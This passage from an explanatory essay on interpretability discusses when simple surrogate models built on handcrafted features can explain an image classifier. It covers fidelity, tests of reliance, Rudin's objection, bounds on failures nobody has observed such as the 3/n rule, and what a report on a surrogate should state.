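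If nobody has bounded or described the residual, the laboratory can still say that the network uses aspect ratio, but not how often something else overrides it. It also can't conclude that the network ignores a feature just because the surrogate doesn't use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly warns that a model may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in a simplified copy of its internal computations.

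### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that "explanations must be wrong". A surrogate that matched the classifier everywhere would make the classifier unnecessary, and any other surrogate misdescribes it somewhere. If a surrogate disagrees with the classifier in 10 per cent of cases, users who can't tell which cases those are can't trust any of its explanations.

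One reply is that science uses many useful approximations. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is slightly wrong for every moving object, but physicists know that the relative error is about ¾(v/c)², where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, the error is below 1 per cent. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) compares surrogates to approximate models of this kind, which it describes as extremely useful to experts who know when and where they break down, but capable of giving false assurance.

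*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) answers Rudin along the same lines. It adds that an interpretable model is also an imperfect approximation, but of the world rather than of another model. It also requires users to know where an explanation departs from the classifier, but concedes that it offers no measurable criteria for this. Without such criteria, the comparison with physics is too favorable to surrogates, because no formula gives a surrogate's error in advance.

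The laboratory can supply some criteria by finding where the surrogate's errors fall. Suppose the surrogate agrees with the network on 90 per cent of cells. If the disagreements are spread evenly, every explanation has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and Rudin's objection stands. But if they all occur among the fifth of cells with an aspect ratio between 1.4 and 1.6, the surrogate agrees with the network on only half the cells in that range and on every test cell outside it. The laboratory can then use it for the other four-fifths of cells and make no claim about those in the range. For a surrogate made of rules, *Unifying VXAI* describes a convenient measure, the precision of each rule, which is the share of the cells it covers that the network labels as the rule does.

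Rudin considers it a more important problem that a surrogate can match a model's output using features the model does not use. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear surrogate that included race and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead depend nonlinearly on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. No level of fidelity could settle this dispute, so reliance has to be a separate premise. Rudin proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions", a name that suits any surrogate whose features have not passed a test of reliance.

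She recommends using an interpretable model from the start. She reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into those networks too. Whether a few handcrafted features can replace a network depends on the task. On W jets, a physicist could reasonably use the six known features instead of the network, but on the hardest semi-visible jets, giving up the network would reduce accuracy much more.

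### Different surrogates for one classifier

Vidal and Ferry point out that many tasks have several models that are almost equally accurate but use different features. This makes it easier to choose an understandable model but harder to explain an existing one, because several surrogates may fit it equally well. The two sets of features that matched the W-jet network equally closely had only jet mass in common.

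Different methods can give different answers even with the same features. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) traces some of the disagreement to effects that a sum of separate contributions can't express. Suppose a network adds 4 to the score of any cell that is both long and dark, and nothing to other cells. If all four combinations of long or short and dark or pale are equally common, the best additive surrogate gives length an effect of 2, the average of 0 for pale cells and 4 for dark ones. All three numbers correctly describe the effect of length, but for different sets of cells. In the paper's experiments, trees, which can represent such combinations, tended to be more accurate than additive explanations, but practitioners in its user study made better use of the additive ones.

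Tests of reliance can often distinguish between surrogates that score the same on ordinary photographs. In the second laboratory, editing a single cell does this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the general principle that removing questions from a test never reduces the number of explanations that answer all the remaining questions correctly.

An edit can leave the label unchanged even when the network uses the edited feature. Suppose a network labels a cell "elongated" if it is either long or dark. If a cell is both, neither shortening nor brightening it alone changes the label, so the laboratory might conclude that the network uses neither feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions. Here the laboratory could change both features at once, or start with a short, pale cell and change either one.

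Choosing the simplest surrogate may also help, but two equally simple ones can remain. In that case, researchers should report every surrogate that fits, not only the one the software returned.

Two further checks test the procedure itself. The first, also recommended in the position paper, is to repeat the analysis on networks with random weights. An untrained network might give brighter cells higher scores because its inputs are larger. If brightness explains almost as much variance in untrained networks as in the trained one, we have learned little from the surrogate about what training did. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 networks are enough for a test at the 5 per cent level.

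*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes the other check, which is to try the method on a transparent model with a known rule. The laboratory could write a program that scores cells by brightness alone and see whether the method identifies brightness and rejects aspect ratio.

### How much fidelity is enough

A fidelity threshold, whether 80 or 99 per cent, is arbitrary until someone specifies what the surrogate is for. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network on 99 per cent of 10,000 cells. If the laboratory wants to know what share of the cells the network calls elongated, the surrogate's answer is off by at most one percentage point. If doctors act on individual cells, the surrogate is wrong about the network's output for 100 of them. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the related point that even one false positive or false negative from a classifier may be too many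 when the stakes are high. A much weaker surrogate can expose an artefact. If brightness explains 30 per cent of the variance within each class, the laboratory has reason to check its lamp.

A percentage also needs something to compare it with. In the cell example, the true class explains 69 per cent of the variance in the score, the better set of features 77 per cent, and a retrained copy of the network 82 per cent. The features therefore cover about three fifths of the 13-point gap between the true class and the retrained copy.

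A surrogate's fidelity may also come mostly from the easy part of the task. Within-class R² and per-class agreement reveal this, and they can narrow the claim to certain classes. ELUDE's student never matched the network on seven of the 16 scene groups, so its attributes explain nothing about how the network recognises those seven. The student's high recall for homes and hotels doesn't prove that it explains that group well either, because a student that predicts "home" too often will also have high recall for homes. Judging this also requires the fraction of the student's "home" predictions that match the network's.

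### A mark on one image in 1,000

Suppose a network labels cells by aspect ratio alone, unless the photograph contains a speck of ink, in which case it returns the opposite label. One photograph in 1,000 has a speck. A surrogate that uses only aspect ratio has a fidelity of 99.9 per cent, yet it leaves out the effect of the speck, which is what the network's users most need to know.

If one photograph in 1,000 has a speck, a test on 1,000 random photographs has a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including no specks. The laboratory would need about 3,000 photographs for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

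The same calculation gives a limit on failures that nobody has seen. If the surrogate and the network disagree on a share p of images, the chance of no disagreement in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this chance to 0.05 to find the highest rate compatible with the test at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation 3/n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 patients. If there are no disagreements on the laboratory's 300 held-out photographs, the 95 per cent upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 1 per cent. A single disagreement would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per cent.

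If the laboratory tests 1,000 photographs and happens to find no specks, it will report that the surrogate and the network disagree on at most 0.3 per cent of images. The report is correct, since the real rate is 0.1 per cent, but the laboratory still does not know about the speck. The limit applies only to photographs drawn in the same way as the test set, so it would not hold at a clinic whose pen leaves a speck on every slide, where the surrogate would be wrong about every cell.

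The images also have to be independent. If specks affect whole slides, a thousand cells from ten slides are closer to ten observations, and even if none of the ten slides is affected, up to 26 per cent of all slides could still be. The test must also be able to detect the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers told that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a speck lowered a score from 8 to 2 without changing the label, only comparing scores would reveal the effect.

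*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a cautious upper limit, such as the one from the 3/n rule, can mislead when people use it in later calculations. It recommends starting from what is already known about the likely rate. After 1,000 images without a disagreement, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent. If all rates were equally likely beforehand, the expected rate is about 0.1 per cent, so a laboratory that planned its staffing around 0.3 per cent would prepare for three times as many errors as expected. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.05 per cent. The paper's advice is sensible when good prior information exists, but hardly anyone knows how often image networks have hidden exceptions. Reporting the number of images and disagreements lets readers apply either method.

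Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find a rare failure. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of simple models that stand in for computationally intensive simulations, recommends using uncertainty measures and diagnostic checks to decide where to test next. The laboratory could add specks, scratches and labels to ordinary photographs, and the first speck would reverse the network's classification. This tests only marks someone thinks to try, so it complements the random test, which also covers failures nobody has imagined.

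### Claims about the cells themselves

A complete account of a classifier may not explain the things it classifies. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that accuracy compares a model's predictions with outcomes, and fidelity compares an explanation with the model. Neither tests whether the model reaches its answers in the same way that nature produces the outcomes. For example, we know the exact formula of the network that scores cells by brightness, and it labels every cell in the first laboratory's photographs correctly, but the formula doesn't explain why some cells are elongated, because being dark doesn't cause a cell to be elongated.

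Oh and Jin conclude that explanations can supply hypotheses about the world if outside evidence supports them. In an example from Oh's earlier defence, researchers trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in stained sections of human pancreas and used heatmaps to see which regions influenced the networks' output. They then measured the distance between islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells, and fat cells, and found that it was shorter in patients with diabetes after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. That distance is a handcrafted feature. Its association with diabetes holds whether or not the networks used it, so the association doesn't establish that they did.

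### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when researchers can use open language models to explain closed ones. It found that two models can match in their predictions or internal mechanisms and still differ in which inputs an answer is attributed to. It therefore recommends checking that a surrogate matches its target model in the respect that a claim is about. The table applies this recommendation to surrogates built on handcrafted features.

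| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The features predict the classifier's outputs on images like these | Held-out images from the same population, with a result better than the true class gives | The classifier may use other features that vary with these |
| They predict its outputs on shifted images | Tests on images from other clinics, cameras or ranges of the features | A kind of shift that nobody tested may break the prediction |
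| They are what the classifier uses | Edited or matched images, with a list of what stayed the same | The edit may have changed something else, or another feature may take over |
| Its departures from the surrogate are limited | The number of independent images and disagreements, residuals for each subgroup, and a deliberate search for exceptions | The limit may not hold for images from another source |

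Readers can judge which of these claims a surrogate supports only if they know how the laboratory built and tested it. For the cell example, a report should state:

- the target, here one network's score for "elongated" before its conversion to a probability
- the image set, here 300 held-out photographs, half of them of round cells, from patients whose cells played no part in the fitting
- the number of features and how the laboratory chose them, here area, aspect ratio and mean brightness, all fixed before anyone looked at the scores
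- the baseline, here the share of variance that the true class explains, next to the share for the features
- the estimated ceiling, here at least 80 per cent, from decision trees fitted to the same features
- the residual, here 3 of the 13 units of variance, with an estimate for each of its four sources
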